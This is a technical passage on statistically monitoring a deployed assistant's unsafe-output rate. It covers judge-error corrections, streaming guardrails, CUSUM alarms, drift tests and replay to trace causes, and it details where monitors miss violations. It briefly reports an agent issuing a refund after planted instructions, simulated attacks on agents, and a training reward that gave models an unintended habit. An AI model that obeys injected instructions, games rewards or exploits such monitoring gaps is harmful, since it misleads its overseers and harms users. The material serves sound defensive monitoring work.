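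The three judges in the retrieval experiment disagreed, but they mostly showed the same trends across conditions. A fixed judge can therefore be more reliable for detecting changes in the unsafe-output rate than for measuring the rate itself, as long as the judge's errors stay the same.

### Correcting the flag rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. *Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of unsafe outputs that it flags, and *specificity* (Sp) is the share of safe outputs that it passes. If r is the true unsafe-output rate, the judge flags a share

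f = r · Se + (1 − r) · (1 − Sp)

Suppose 0.2% of the company assistant's answers are unsafe, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. Then new documents enter the store, and their technical language leads the judge to flag more harmless answers, which lowers its specificity to 98%. For 100,000 answers, the results are:

| | Before the new documents | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 200 | 200 |
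| Unsafe answers flagged | 160 | 160 |
| Safe answers flagged | 998 | 1,996 |
| Flag rate | 1.16% | 2.16% |
| Share of flags that are false | 86% | 93% |

The flag rate has almost doubled, although the assistant is as safe as before. An increase in missed unsafe answers is harder to spot. If the documents had instead lowered the judge's sensitivity from 80% to 60%, the judge would miss twice as many unsafe answers, but the flag rate would fall only from 1.16% to 1.12%.

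Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving the equation for the true rate, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

r = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the first column, this gives (0.01158 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.2%, the true rate. To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people label a *calibration set* of answers that the judge has also labelled.

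The set may have to be very large if violations are rare. Most of the uncertainty in the example comes from the specificity. If people have labelled m safe answers, the standard error of the corrected rate is roughly

√(Sp · (1 − Sp) / m) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With 1,000 safe answers, the uncertainty is 0.4 percentage points, twice the rate the deployer wants to measure. Reducing it to 0.05 points would take about 63,000 safe answers. The correction is more useful when the judge flags a large share of answers, as in a sample of harmful requests. In an example by Lee and colleagues, a judge gave the label of interest to 30% of answers, and about 200 human labels produced a 95% confidence interval less than 10 points wide.

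### When the correction misleads

Lee and colleagues prove that the correction still works if the share of unsafe answers differs between the calibration set and live traffic, but they assume that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. In the example, the new documents break that assumption. If the deployer keeps using the old specificity of 99%, the corrected rate becomes (0.02156 − 0.01) / 0.79 = 1.46%, more than seven times the true rate.

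*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that such errors grow in proportion to 1/J, where J is the correction's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1. A one-point error in specificity adds about 1.3 points to the corrected rate if J is 0.79, and about 3.3 points if J is 0.3.

Low values of J occur in practice. Fiedler had language models judge two other models' answers to exam questions. On biology, one judge's J was 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. In one comparison, using one model's calibration for both led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. The test measured correctness rather than safety, but the same formula applies to both. A deployer that switches models therefore needs new human labels before it compares the corrected rates.

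The correction also fails if the judge never flags anything. Zhang and colleagues point out that the true rate cannot be recovered from a flag rate of zero, like their gate's. If sensitivity is zero and specificity is 100%, the correction's denominator is zero too.

### Checking an answer during generation

An output guardrail delays the answer if it waits for the complete text, but if it runs after the answer appears, the employee may have already read it. A monitor can instead check the text as the model generates it, but then it has to judge an unfinished answer. For example, an answer that begins "To silence the alarm" might go on to give a forbidden procedure or the facilities desk's phone number. *FreoStream* (2026) says that sensitive but harmless answers get blocked partly because the rest of the text isn't available yet.

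According to *SentGuard* (2026), running safety checks after every token gives unstable verdicts and frequent false alarms. The paper proposes checking each completed sentence while the model writes the next, and releasing only sentences that pass.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies how to turn such checks into alarms with a known false-alarm rate. After each step (a token, a line of reasoning or a whole reply), a separate *verifier* model estimates the probability that the output so far is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this probability falls below a threshold λ.

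To choose λ, the deployer first decides what share of safe outputs may trigger an alarm, the tolerance ε. It then runs the monitor on n recorded outputs that people have labelled safe. If k of them trigger an alarm at a given threshold, the deployer picks the highest threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

With 199 safe outputs for calibration and a tolerance of 5%, at most 9 of those outputs may trigger an alarm. This keeps the false-alarm rate on new outputs within 5% on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter version keeps the rate within 5% for all but a chosen small share of calibration sets, but it needs more data and catches fewer unsafe outputs.

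Schirmer and colleagues tested both versions on mathematical solutions and two sets of harmful exchanges, and false alarms stayed within the tolerance. The share of unsafe outputs caught depended heavily on the verifier. The monitor caught close to 100% in a set of single-turn exchanges, where the verifier had been trained on the same dataset to detect harm token by token. It caught less than 80% in multi-turn conversations with people trying to provoke harmful replies, where Llama Guard was the verifier.

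They also compared their threshold with *e-valuators*, which learn how scores usually develop at each step and test whether a new sequence looks more like the unsafe ones. In some tests e-valuators caught more failures, but the simple threshold caught them earlier. On mathematical solutions, the threshold on average raised the alarm about halfway through.

Using the model's own token probabilities takes almost no extra computation, but at a tolerance of about 30% this method caught only around half of the wrong solutions, while a separate verifier caught over 90%.

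A 5% false-alarm rate would be far too high for blocking the company assistant's answers. At that rate, if 0.2% of answers are unsafe and the monitor catches 80% of them, 100,000 answers would produce 160 correct alarms and 4,990 false ones. To guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 0.05%, the rate Anthropic reported for its live system, the rule above needs at least 1,999 safe outputs, none of which may trigger an alarm.

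The guarantee also requires the calibration outputs to come from the same distribution as live traffic. Outputs recorded before someone uploaded the security audits would not meet this condition if the verifier gives lower scores to answers that use the audits. The deployer then has to label recent answers and set the threshold again.

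## How to tell a real rise in unsafe outputs from chance

Even with a perfect judge, the measured unsafe-output rate would vary from day to day because it comes from a sample. Suppose 0.2% of the company assistant's answers are unsafe and the deployer labels 1,000 random answers a day. It will find two unsafe answers a day on average, but none on about one day in seven and at least five on about one day in nineteen. The deployer therefore has to decide whether a rise is more than chance before looking for its cause.

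### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a random sample of 3,000 answers contains no unsafe ones. If the true rate is r, the probability of such a sample is (1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

If a sample of about 3,000 outputs contains no unsafe ones, the 95% upper bound on the rate of unsafe outputs is about 0.1%, or one in 1,000. For any large sample of n outputs with no unsafe ones, the bound is about 3/n.

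This is often too weak to be useful. In the example at the start, the rate for all traffic rose from 57 to 120 unsafe answers per 100,000. A sample of 3,000 answers would contain no unsafe ones 18% of the time before the rise and 3% of the time after it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, the deployer would need about 35,000 labelled answers from each period.

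Sampling only answers to harmful requests reduces the number of labels needed. The unsafe rate among these answers rose from 5.7% to 12%, and about 315 labels from each period would be enough to detect that rise. However, the deployer must first find the harmful requests, and would have to count them separately to notice if they became more common.

A sample of live traffic also contains only one answer to each request, although the same request can get a safe answer one time and an unsafe one the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that repeated sampling produced a harmful answer to many more requests than a single sample did. One answer per request is enough to estimate the average rate, but not to identify which requests are risky. Sampling thousands of answers to each request would take too much compute, so the paper uses *importance sampling*,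 which draws answers from a model altered to produce harmful answers more often, then reweights them according to how likely the original model is to produce them.

### Sampling more where the risk is higher

A deployer can also find more unsafe answers with the same number of labels by sampling suspicious traffic more heavily. It then has to weight each answer by the inverse of its chance of selection. In the earlier sampling plan, the company kept all 300 flagged requests out of 100,000 and 2% of the rest, or 1,994. Suppose reviewers find 60 unsafe answers among the flagged requests and one among the others. Each flagged request represents only itself, but each of the others represents 50 requests:

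(60 × 1 + 1 × 50) / 100,000 = 0.11%

Without weights, the result would be 61 out of 2,294, or 2.7%. In this example, the single unsafe answer outside the flagged group accounts for almost half of the weighted estimate, which is a weakness of this plan. If the random draw had missed that answer, the estimate would have been 0.06%.

Risk scores allow a finer division than flagged and unflagged. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run daily at Pinterest, an image-sharing site, for over a year. It estimates what share of views went to posts that break a policy. The posts come from users rather than a chatbot, but the sampling problem is the same. The chance of selecting a post is proportional to

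views × (sᵞ + ε)

where s is a risk score from an existing safety model. The exponent γ determines how strongly the sample favours risky posts, and the small constant ε ensures that every post has some chance of selection. A language model then labels the sample. The risk score never serves as a label, so a change in the safety model should make the estimate less precise but not biased. For the company assistant, the guardrail's score could play the part of s.

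In three policy areas, the method with γ = 1 found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. Weighting too strongly can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by another 15%. At γ = 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, because an occasional violation with a low risk score received a very large weight. Pinterest therefore monitors the *effective sample size*, (Σa)² / Σa², where a is each item's weight in the estimate. This approximates how many equally weighted labels would give the same precision.

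### Why repeated tests cause false alarms

A significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in 5% of cases when nothing has changed. If the deployer tests each day's fresh sample against the baseline, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

and it should expect about 18 false alarms a year. Testing all the data so far, instead of only the latest day, doesn't solve the problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a standard lower confidence bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. It was wrong about that often when they checked it once. When they checked it after every new observation, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at some point soon passed 10%.

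One remedy is to divide the error allowance among the tests so that it never runs out. Test number i could use the level

(6/π²) · 5% / i²

These levels add up to 5% over an unlimited number of tests. But the level on day 30 is only 0.003%, so the deployer would need very strong evidence to raise an alarm. The correction is stricter than necessary because it ignores how much successive tests overlap. In the simulation, it gave much looser bounds than a method designed for continuous checking.

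### Sequential risk monitoring

Podkopaev and Ramdas developed such a method for deployed models. In their terms, *risk* is the average of any bounded measure of error. With a label of 1 for an unsafe output and 0 for a safe one, it is the unsafe-output rate. The method uses these quantities:

- The *baseline risk* R₀ is the true rate at acceptance. From a labelled acceptance sample, the deployer calculates an upper bound U₀.
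- The *running risk* R̄ₜ is the average true rate over all periods since then, (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₜ) / t. From the labels so far, the deployer calculates a lower bound Lₜ.
- The *tolerance* ε is the largest increase that the deployer is willing to accept.

The monitor raises an alarm as soon as

Lₜ > U₀ + ε

The lower bound has to be *always valid*, which means that, with a stated probability, it stays below the true running risk at every moment. A false alarm can occur only if U₀ is too low or Lₜ is too high at some time. If each of these has a probability of at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even over years of daily checks.

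The choice of bound matters a great deal for rare events. Suppose 20 of 10,000 answers were unsafe at acceptance, a rate of 0.2%. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the fact that labels lie between 0 and 1, gives an upper bound of

0.2% + √(ln(1/0.025) / 20,000) ≈ 1.6%

An eightfold rise would then not trigger the alarm. A bound that accounts for how rarely the label is 1 gives an upper limit of 0.31% for the baseline. With a tolerance of 0.2 percentage points, the alarm limit is 0.51%, compared with 0.4% if the deployer knew the baseline exactly. For this reason, Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that adapt to the variance. For the running risk, they use one that remains valid if the rate changes over time.

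The method ignores changes that do no harm. One experiment monitored the errors of a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits when it was given images distorted in several ways. Only shifting the digits to a new position consistently caused a harmful rise in errors, although it looks like the mildest distortion to a person.

The guarantee assumes independent observations. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points out that this is hard to defend for language models, since users adapt to earlier answers and tools feed their results back into the context. Violations also cluster within sessions. If the company labels five answers from each of 200 sessions and the correlation between labels in a session is 0.3, its 1,000 labels are worth only about

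1,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) ≈ 455

independent ones. Sampling one answer per session, and weighting it by the session's length, reduces the problem. Weighted labels can be far above 1, however, so the deployer must rescale them before applying a bound for values between 0 and 1, and large weights make the bound looser.

### Adding a judge to a few human labels

Sequential risk monitoring needs correct labels, which usually means human reviewers. A judge can label far more answers but makes errors. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine both kinds of label. At each step, the judge alone labels N answers, while the judge and a person both label another n. If ỹ is the judge's label and y the person's, the estimate of the rate is

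R̂ₜ = (η/N) · Σ ỹ + (1/n) · Σ (y − η · ỹ)

The first sum covers the N answers that only the judge labelled, and the second covers the n answers that both the judge and humans labelled. The number η determines how much the estimate relies on the judge. At η = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels.

Suppose the judge flags 12% of 1,500 answers. On another 100 answers, the judge flags 13 and people mark 10 as unsafe. With η = 1, the estimate is

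12% + (10% − 13%) = 9%

The human labels alone would give 10%. The judge flagged a larger share of the 100 answers than of the 1,500, which suggests that the 100 happened to contain more unsafe answers than usual, and the formula adjusts for this.

The estimate is unbiased for any η and any judge. Both sets are random samples of the same traffic, so the judge's labels have the same expected average in each and cancel out in expectation. The estimate stays unbiased even if the judge's errors change from one step to the next, because each step brings new human labels. This is an advantage over the correction for sensitivity and specificity, which fails when new documents change the judge's error rates.

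The alarm rule is the same as before, with bounds calculated from the new estimates. The guarantee is also the same, since the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the error probabilities of the two bounds. The deployer may adjust η along the way, provided that each choice depends only on earlier data. The value that makes the estimate least variable is

η = Cov(y, ỹ) / ((1 + n/N) · Var(ỹ))

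so the method relies more on a judge whose labels agree closely with people's.

To test the method on a language model, Zhang and colleagues monitored the small model Qwen2-VL-2B as it answered questions from five benchmarks. From step 200, they added questions that a larger model in the same family had got wrong. Each step supplied one correct label and 15 unlabelled answers. The true running risk passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500. With correct labels alone, the alarm came at about step 530. Adding the judge shortened the delay from about 250 steps to about 220, or by about 12%.

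Better judges led to earlier alarms. When the method adjusted η over time, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five judges and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. With η fixed at 1, the alarm came at step 528 with the weakest judge, almost no earlier than with no judge.

The experiment counted wrong answers rather than unsafe ones, and it allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a system whose alarms require staff to respond. Errors were also much more common than violations usually are. This matters because the combined estimate can range from −η to 1 + η instead of from 0 to 1, which loosens the bound. The judge speeds up detection only if it reduces the variance enough to compensate.

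Zhang and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the delay when the rate is too high at the start. The table shows the formula's results for the company assistant, with one human label and 15 judge labels per step. The judge has 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, as before, and the lower bound has a 2.5% error probability.

| Answers monitored | True rate | Alarm limit | Human labels needed without the judge | With the judge |
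|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 1.0% | 0.4% | about 2,820 | about 2,750 |
| Answers to harmful requests | 12% | 7.7% | about 530 | about 420 |

The judge saves only about 2% of the human work across all answers, but more than 20% on answers to harmful requests. The method therefore suits samples where unsafe answers are fairly common.

### Why a running average responds slowly

The running risk includes every period since acceptance, so a long safe history hides a recent problem. Suppose the unsafe-output rate stays at 0.2% for 100 days and then jumps to 1.0%, with equal traffic every day. After d more days, the true running risk is

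(100 × 0.2% + d × 1.0%) / (100 + d)

This exceeds the limit of 0.4%, the baseline plus a tolerance of 0.2 points, only when d is more than 33.3. So the average takes 34 days to pass the limit, even if the deployer knows every label. Sampling error adds to the delay. If the rise came after a full year at the baseline rate, the average would take 122 days to pass the limit.

Zhang and colleagues chose the running average to detect lasting decline rather than brief violations. It shows whether the assistant has been less safe on average than the deployer agreed to accept. A deployer that wants to know whether something changed last Tuesday needs a statistic that gives less weight to older data.

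### Sliding windows

The simplest such statistic is the average over the last few days. In the same example, a seven-day average passes 0.4% on the second day after the jump:

(5 × 0.2% + 2 × 1.0%) / 7 ≈ 0.43%

Shorter windows reveal a rise sooner but contain fewer labels. With 1,000 labels a day, the unsafe-output rate in a one-day window would exceed 0.4% by chance about once every 19 days.

Pinterest uses seven-day averages and alerts a member of staff when the change from one week to the next is larger than the system can reliably detect. If the daily estimate has a standard error σ, the smallest change that a comparison of two weeks detects 80% of the time, at the 5% level, is about

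(1.96 + 0.84) · √(2/7) · σ

If 0.2% of outputs are unsafe and 1,000 randomly sampled outputs are labeled each day, the standard deviation of the daily estimate is 0.14 percentage points. The smallest detectable change is 0.21 points, which would roughly double the rate. Pinterest uses weighted sampling and 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, and its smallest detectable change is 5% to 6.5% in relative terms.

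Dobi and colleagues describe the formula as a best case because it assumes that errors on successive days are independent. In many policy areas, changes in topic and in how the labelling model classifies ambiguous cases cause more of the daily variation than sampling does, and more labels don't reduce this part of the variation. After an alert, Pinterest first labels the same posts again and sends the most influential ones to experts.

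Comparing each week with the one before also misses slow change. A rate that grows by 5% a week doubles in about 14 weeks, though no single week's rise is large enough to notice. The deployer should compare the current window with the acceptance baseline as well.

### Cumulative sums

A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) test doesn't need a fixed window. It adds up evidence for a change and starts again from zero whenever the evidence points the other way. The deployer chooses a normal rate r₀ and a bad rate r₁ that it wants to detect quickly. After each label x, the test updates its score W:

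Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + ℓ(xₜ)), starting from W₀ = 0

Here ℓ(x) is the logarithm of how much more likely the label is at the bad rate than at the normal one. For r₀ = 0.2% and r₁ = 1.0%, the steps are:

- unsafe answer: ln(1.0 / 0.2) = +1.609
- safe answer: ln(99.0 / 99.8) = −0.00805

One unsafe answer raises the score, W, by as much as 200 safe answers lower it. At the normal rate, one answer in 500 is unsafe, so W keeps returning to zero. At 1.0%, one in 100 is unsafe, and W climbs. The test raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. Because W can't fall below zero, 100 quiet days don't leave it with a large negative value that a later rise would first have to make up.

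A lower threshold detects a change sooner but makes false alarms more likely. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrate this with a shift too small to see in a plot of the data. A threshold of 2 detected the shift after 60 observations. A threshold of 1 would have been faster, but it gave a false alarm long before the shift.

They also give an approximation for the delay. If the average time to a false alarm is to be A labels, the threshold is b = ln A, and the average delay is about ln A / D. The quantity D, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the average step of the score at the bad rate:

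D = 0.01 × 1.609 − 0.99 × 0.00805 ≈ 0.0081

With 1,000 labels a day, this gives:

| Average time to a false alarm | Threshold | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 9.2 | 1.1 days |
| 100 days | 11.5 | 1.4 days |
| 2.7 years | 13.8 | 1.7 days |

Making the CUSUM test's false alarms ten times rarer adds only about seven hours of delay. No test with the same false-alarm rate can have a much shorter average delay, since the CUSUM test's average delay approaches the theoretical minimum as false alarms become rarer. Unlike sequential risk monitoring, the CUSUM test will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough.

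The result depends on the choice of r₁. If the rate only doubles to 0.4%, the average step in this example is still negative, so the score keeps falling back to zero. A second CUSUM test designed for 0.4% would detect the doubling in about 15 days, with a false alarm every 100 days. The deployer can run both tests but will get more false alarms. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) uses CUSUM tests to detect falling accuracy at companies that host open models. It gives the general rule that the detection delay scales as 1/Δ², where Δ is the size of the change.

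The test also needs an accurate normal rate. If the true normal rate is 0.3% and the deployer enters 0.2%, false alarms will come more often than planned. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe an alternative that needs no assumed bad rate. It starts a new sequential test at every time step and raises an alarm when any of these tests does. If each test has a false-alarm probability δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps.

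### Drift tests that need no safety labels

All these methods need outputs labeled for safety. Many monitoring systems instead test whether the inputs have changed. They may compare the topics of this month's requests with last month's, or compare the requests' *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. These tests take few resources and can cover all traffic, but they don't measure whether the outputs are safe.

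Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, describe a live system at Microsoft. A language model labels each interaction with an office assistant on features such as topic, tone and purpose, and the system adds others such as length, for 21 features in total. Only these descriptions leave the live environment, so engineers never see the users' text. The system then measures the *Jensen–Shannon distance* between two distributions P and O of each feature:

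√( (½ · KL(P, M) + ½ · KL(O, M)) / ln 2 )

where M is the average of P and O, and KL is the same divergence as in the CUSUM test. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

The company assistant's traffic shows why this is a poor substitute for the unsafe-output rate:

| Change | Distance between request distributions | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|
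| Password questions grow from 10% to 30% of requests | 0.22 | No increase |
| Harmful requests grow from 1% to 2.1% | 0.04 | About twice as many |
| An archive of security audits enters the document store | 0 | About twice as many |

An alarm set at 0.1 would go off only for the harmless change. A drift test on the retrieved passages could detect the archive, but it would also flag every large upload of harmless documents.

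Research on other kinds of model shows that inputs can change substantially without making a model less accurate. In *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a model predicted people's incomes from census records. When the records changed from men to women, the inputs shifted substantially, yet accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) notes that tests of the input distribution are known for such false alarms. These tests can also miss a real problem, because answers can become less safe while the requests stay the same, as the archive of security audits shows.

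Even a drift test that includes the correct answers may not distinguish harmful change from harmless change. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried one that checks whether the data still look like a random sequence from a single source. It behaved similarly under slow harmless drift and slow harmful drift. It also failed to detect a harmful shift that was present from the first observation, because the data did not change after that.

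Some newer methods try to estimate harm without labels. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, look for growing disagreement among predictive models and report few false alarms when a shift does no harm. They tested their method on standard benchmarks and hospital data, not on generated text. In an image experiment by Zhang and colleagues, errors passed the limit at step 600. Their combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor using labels alone raised one at about step 800. A monitor without new labels never raised an alarm.

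Drift tests are still useful for checking whether the acceptance tests resemble current traffic. Levit and colleagues compared an old hand-made test set for Excel tasks with a week of live requests, and the match scored 0.28 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. The assistant's accuracy score was 4.29 out of 5 on the old set but 3.71 on a synthetic set that matched the traffic, so the old set had overstated its accuracy.

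A deployer can also use a drift alarm to choose which outputs to label. If questions about legal matters suddenly triple, the deployer can label 300 of the answers before deciding whether anything is wrong. Only some features warrant this extra labeling when they drift. In data from 5,293 interactions, seven of Microsoft's 21 features had a stable relationship with user satisfaction, and each improved predictions only slightly. Satisfaction is different from safety, so a deployer would have to repeat the analysis with safety labels.

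### How slices multiply the tests

An overall rate of unsafe outputs can hide a problem in one part of the traffic, so a deployer will want separate rates for each document source, tool version and turn number. A single sample can easily provide all of these rates if each answer's record includes those three details. Pinterest gets all its breakdowns from one daily sample this way.

Suppose the company assistant has 30 document folders, 10 recent combinations of tool versions and 10 groups of turn numbers. Testing each of these 50 slices once at the 5% level would produce 2.5 false alarms on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 92%. Each slice also has few labels. A folder that supplies a thirtieth of the answers gets about 33 of the 1,000 daily labels, so at an unsafe rate of 0.2%, the sample would include one unsafe answer from that folder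 about every 15 days.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the error level by the number of tests, which gives 0.1% for each of the 50. This limits the chance of any false alarm but makes real changes harder to detect. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* instead limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. It sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most

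k · q / K

where q is the permitted false discovery rate. It then reports the k slices with the smallest p-values. With q = 10% and 50 slices, a single alarm needs a p-value of 0.2%, but if five slices changed together, each needs only 1%. This helps when one new archive affects several folders.

These corrections apply to one round of tests, but continuous monitoring repeats the tests. In *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) prove that any monitor with a finite average time to a false alarm, such as a CUSUM test, has a worst-case false discovery rate of 100%, however long the first alarm takes to arrive. This is because the monitor will eventually raise an alarm even if no slice ever changes, and everything in that first report will be false.

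They propose limiting the *error over patience*, the false discovery rate divided by the expected length of monitoring. A deployer that accepts a false discovery rate of 10% over an expected 100 days would set the limit to 0.1% per day. If nothing changes, this limit also guarantees an average of at least 1,000 days before a false alarm. Their procedure keeps a running score for each slice, similar to a CUSUM score, and applies a version of Benjamini–Hochberg to the scores. In simulations with changes at fixed times, it found more of the changed streams than CUSUM tests adjusted for the length of monitoring, and found them sooner. The slices may depend on one another, as the assistant's do, if each score remains valid when the decision to stop uses information from all the slices.

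Other ways of controlling false discoveries can react slowly to late changes. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes procedures whose thresholds rise over time, so late changes face a much higher threshold than early ones. In a system that runs for years, these procedures would have the same weakness as the running average.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas also find that raising a general alarm takes less evidence than identifying which streams changed, because a general test can combine weak signals from many of them. The company could therefore run one CUSUM test on all answers and a few more on slices chosen in advance, such as newly uploaded documents and recently changed tools, and examine the remaining slices only after an alarm. An engineer who searches 50 slices for the worst one will always find one that looks bad, so the company should test the suspicion with new labels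 from that slice.

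## How to trace an alarm to its cause

After an alarm, the deployer knows that the measured unsafe-output rate has probably risen. The cause could still lie in the requests, the context, the model or the judging. The search is quickest if the deployer starts with the cheap checks that might end it:

1. Read a sample of the flagged outputs to confirm that they are unsafe.
2. Check whether the judge or the guardrail has changed.
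3. List every component that differs from before the rise.
4. Find the part of the traffic where the rise is concentrated.
5. Replay requests from that part with the suspected changes swapped in and out.

Replay comes last because it costs the most and needs a short list of suspects.

### Checking the flags and the judge

Reviewers should read flagged answers from before and after the alarm without knowing which period each came from. In the earlier example, new documents raised the judge's flag rate from 1.16% to 2.16%. Suppose reviewers read 100 flagged answers from each period and find 14 unsafe ones from before and 7 from after. The rates of confirmed violations are

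before: 1.16% × 14% ≈ 0.16%

after: 2.16% × 7% ≈ 0.15%

The extra flags were probably false, but samples this small can't rule out a moderate real rise. The reviewers should read more before they close the case.

This check can't show whether the judge has become better at catching violations, which would also raise the confirmed rate. To test for that, the deployer runs the old and new judges on the same stored answers from both periods. If the violation rate doesn't rise between the periods under the old judge, the new judge is the likely cause of the alarm.

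A new model version behind a judge can change its verdicts drastically. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had AI models review research papers awaiting a conference's decision. On the same 183 papers, the share that Claude Opus rated worth accepting was 52 percentage points lower with a later version than with an earlier one. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that when GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini in a judge of search results, it got wrong 28% of the judgments that the older model had got right. Neither study tested safety judges, but many safety judges also run on rented models.

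If the recorded drafts contain no more unsafe answers than before but more of them reach employees, the guardrail is at fault.

### Narrowing the list of suspects

To compare components, the engineer first has to estimate when the rise began, which may be well before the alarm. With a CUSUM test, the last time the score was zero is a rough estimate. The engineer then lists every version, hash and setting that differs between traces from before and after that time. The list should also include alarms from endpoint detectors and tool probes, since a component can change without a new version number.

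*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) reports that practitioners consistently blame the model when quality falls after an update to the software around a coding agent. The study tested successive releases of this software while keeping the model fixed.

To find where the rise is concentrated, the engineer compares each part's share of unsafe outputs with its share of traffic. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a comparison for a harmless fault of style, after its models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and other creatures. Responses with the "Nerdy" personality setting made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's traffic but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. This led OpenAI to a training reward for that personality, which favoured answers with creatures in them. The habit had also spread beyond this personality.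 GPT-5.5 never had the setting but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

A source's share of unsafe outputs means little unless it is compared with its share of traffic. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) examined a set of simulated attacks on agents. Responses from outside services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but 84.6% of the test tasks used that route. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also argue that an engineer cannot tell a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished transcript, and has to change the suspected cause and run the system again.

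### Replay as an experiment

Suppose the company assistant now gives unsafe answers to 20% of harmful requests, up from 5%. The two remaining possible causes are the archive of security audits and a new model behind the endpoint. The engineer draws 200 harmful requests at random from the affected traffic and runs each with all four combinations of old or new documents and old or new model. The system prompt, earlier turns, memory and tool results stay as recorded. For the old documents, the search has to run on a saved copy of the old index. One judge labels all the answers without knowing which combination produced them.

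Two of the combinations also test the replay itself. The new documents with the new model should reproduce the 20%. If they don't, the replay is missing something that affected the outputs. The old documents with the old model should give about 5%. If they also give 20%, the employees' requests may have changed, or the cause may be a component missing from the list.

Each combination needs several runs per request because answers vary. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful prompts under 20 pairings of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got different verdicts in different runs, partly because the judge was inconsistent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict from a single run matched the verdict from many runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 but only 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one run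 at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

Running each of 200 requests five times gives 1,000 answers per combination. Like answers from the same session, repeated answers to one request are not independent. If their correlation is 0.5, the 1,000 answers give about as much information as 333 independent ones, and the standard error for a rate of 20% is about 2 percentage points.

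As with replays of the worst sessions, the engineer has to run the unchanged original as often as the altered version. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, call this control a paired placebo. They restored failed agent runs to the moment before a chosen step, replaced the agent's action, and let the agent continue from there five times. They did the same with the original action and subtracted its success rate from the replacement's. In another dataset they cite, simply running the agent again repaired 6.9% of failures.

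For a long agent run, the engineer may also want to know which step went wrong. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes an agent that issues a refund because a customer's message contained planted instructions. The refund call only carries out a decision made in the step before. Shah's method keeps everything before a given step, has the agent redo that step and the rest of the run many times, and counts how often the bad outcome returns. Early steps always seem to matter, because restarting from one also redoes the decisive step. The method therefore picks the latest step at which restarting still makes a clear difference.

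### When two changes act together

The replay of the company assistant might give these unsafe-output rates:

| | Old documents | New documents |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5% | 7% |
| New model | 6% | 20% |

Neither change alone raises the rate much. The old model usually refuses even with an audit in its context. The new one refuses almost as often when it has only its own knowledge, but it readily summarises an audit. The extra effect of the combination, called the *interaction*, is

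20 − 7 − 6 + 5 = 12 points

The credit for the 15-point rise depends on the order of comparison:

| Order | Documents | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Change the documents first | 5% → 7%: 2 points | 7% → 20%: 13 points |
| Change the model first | 6% → 20%: 14 points | 5% → 6%: 1 point |

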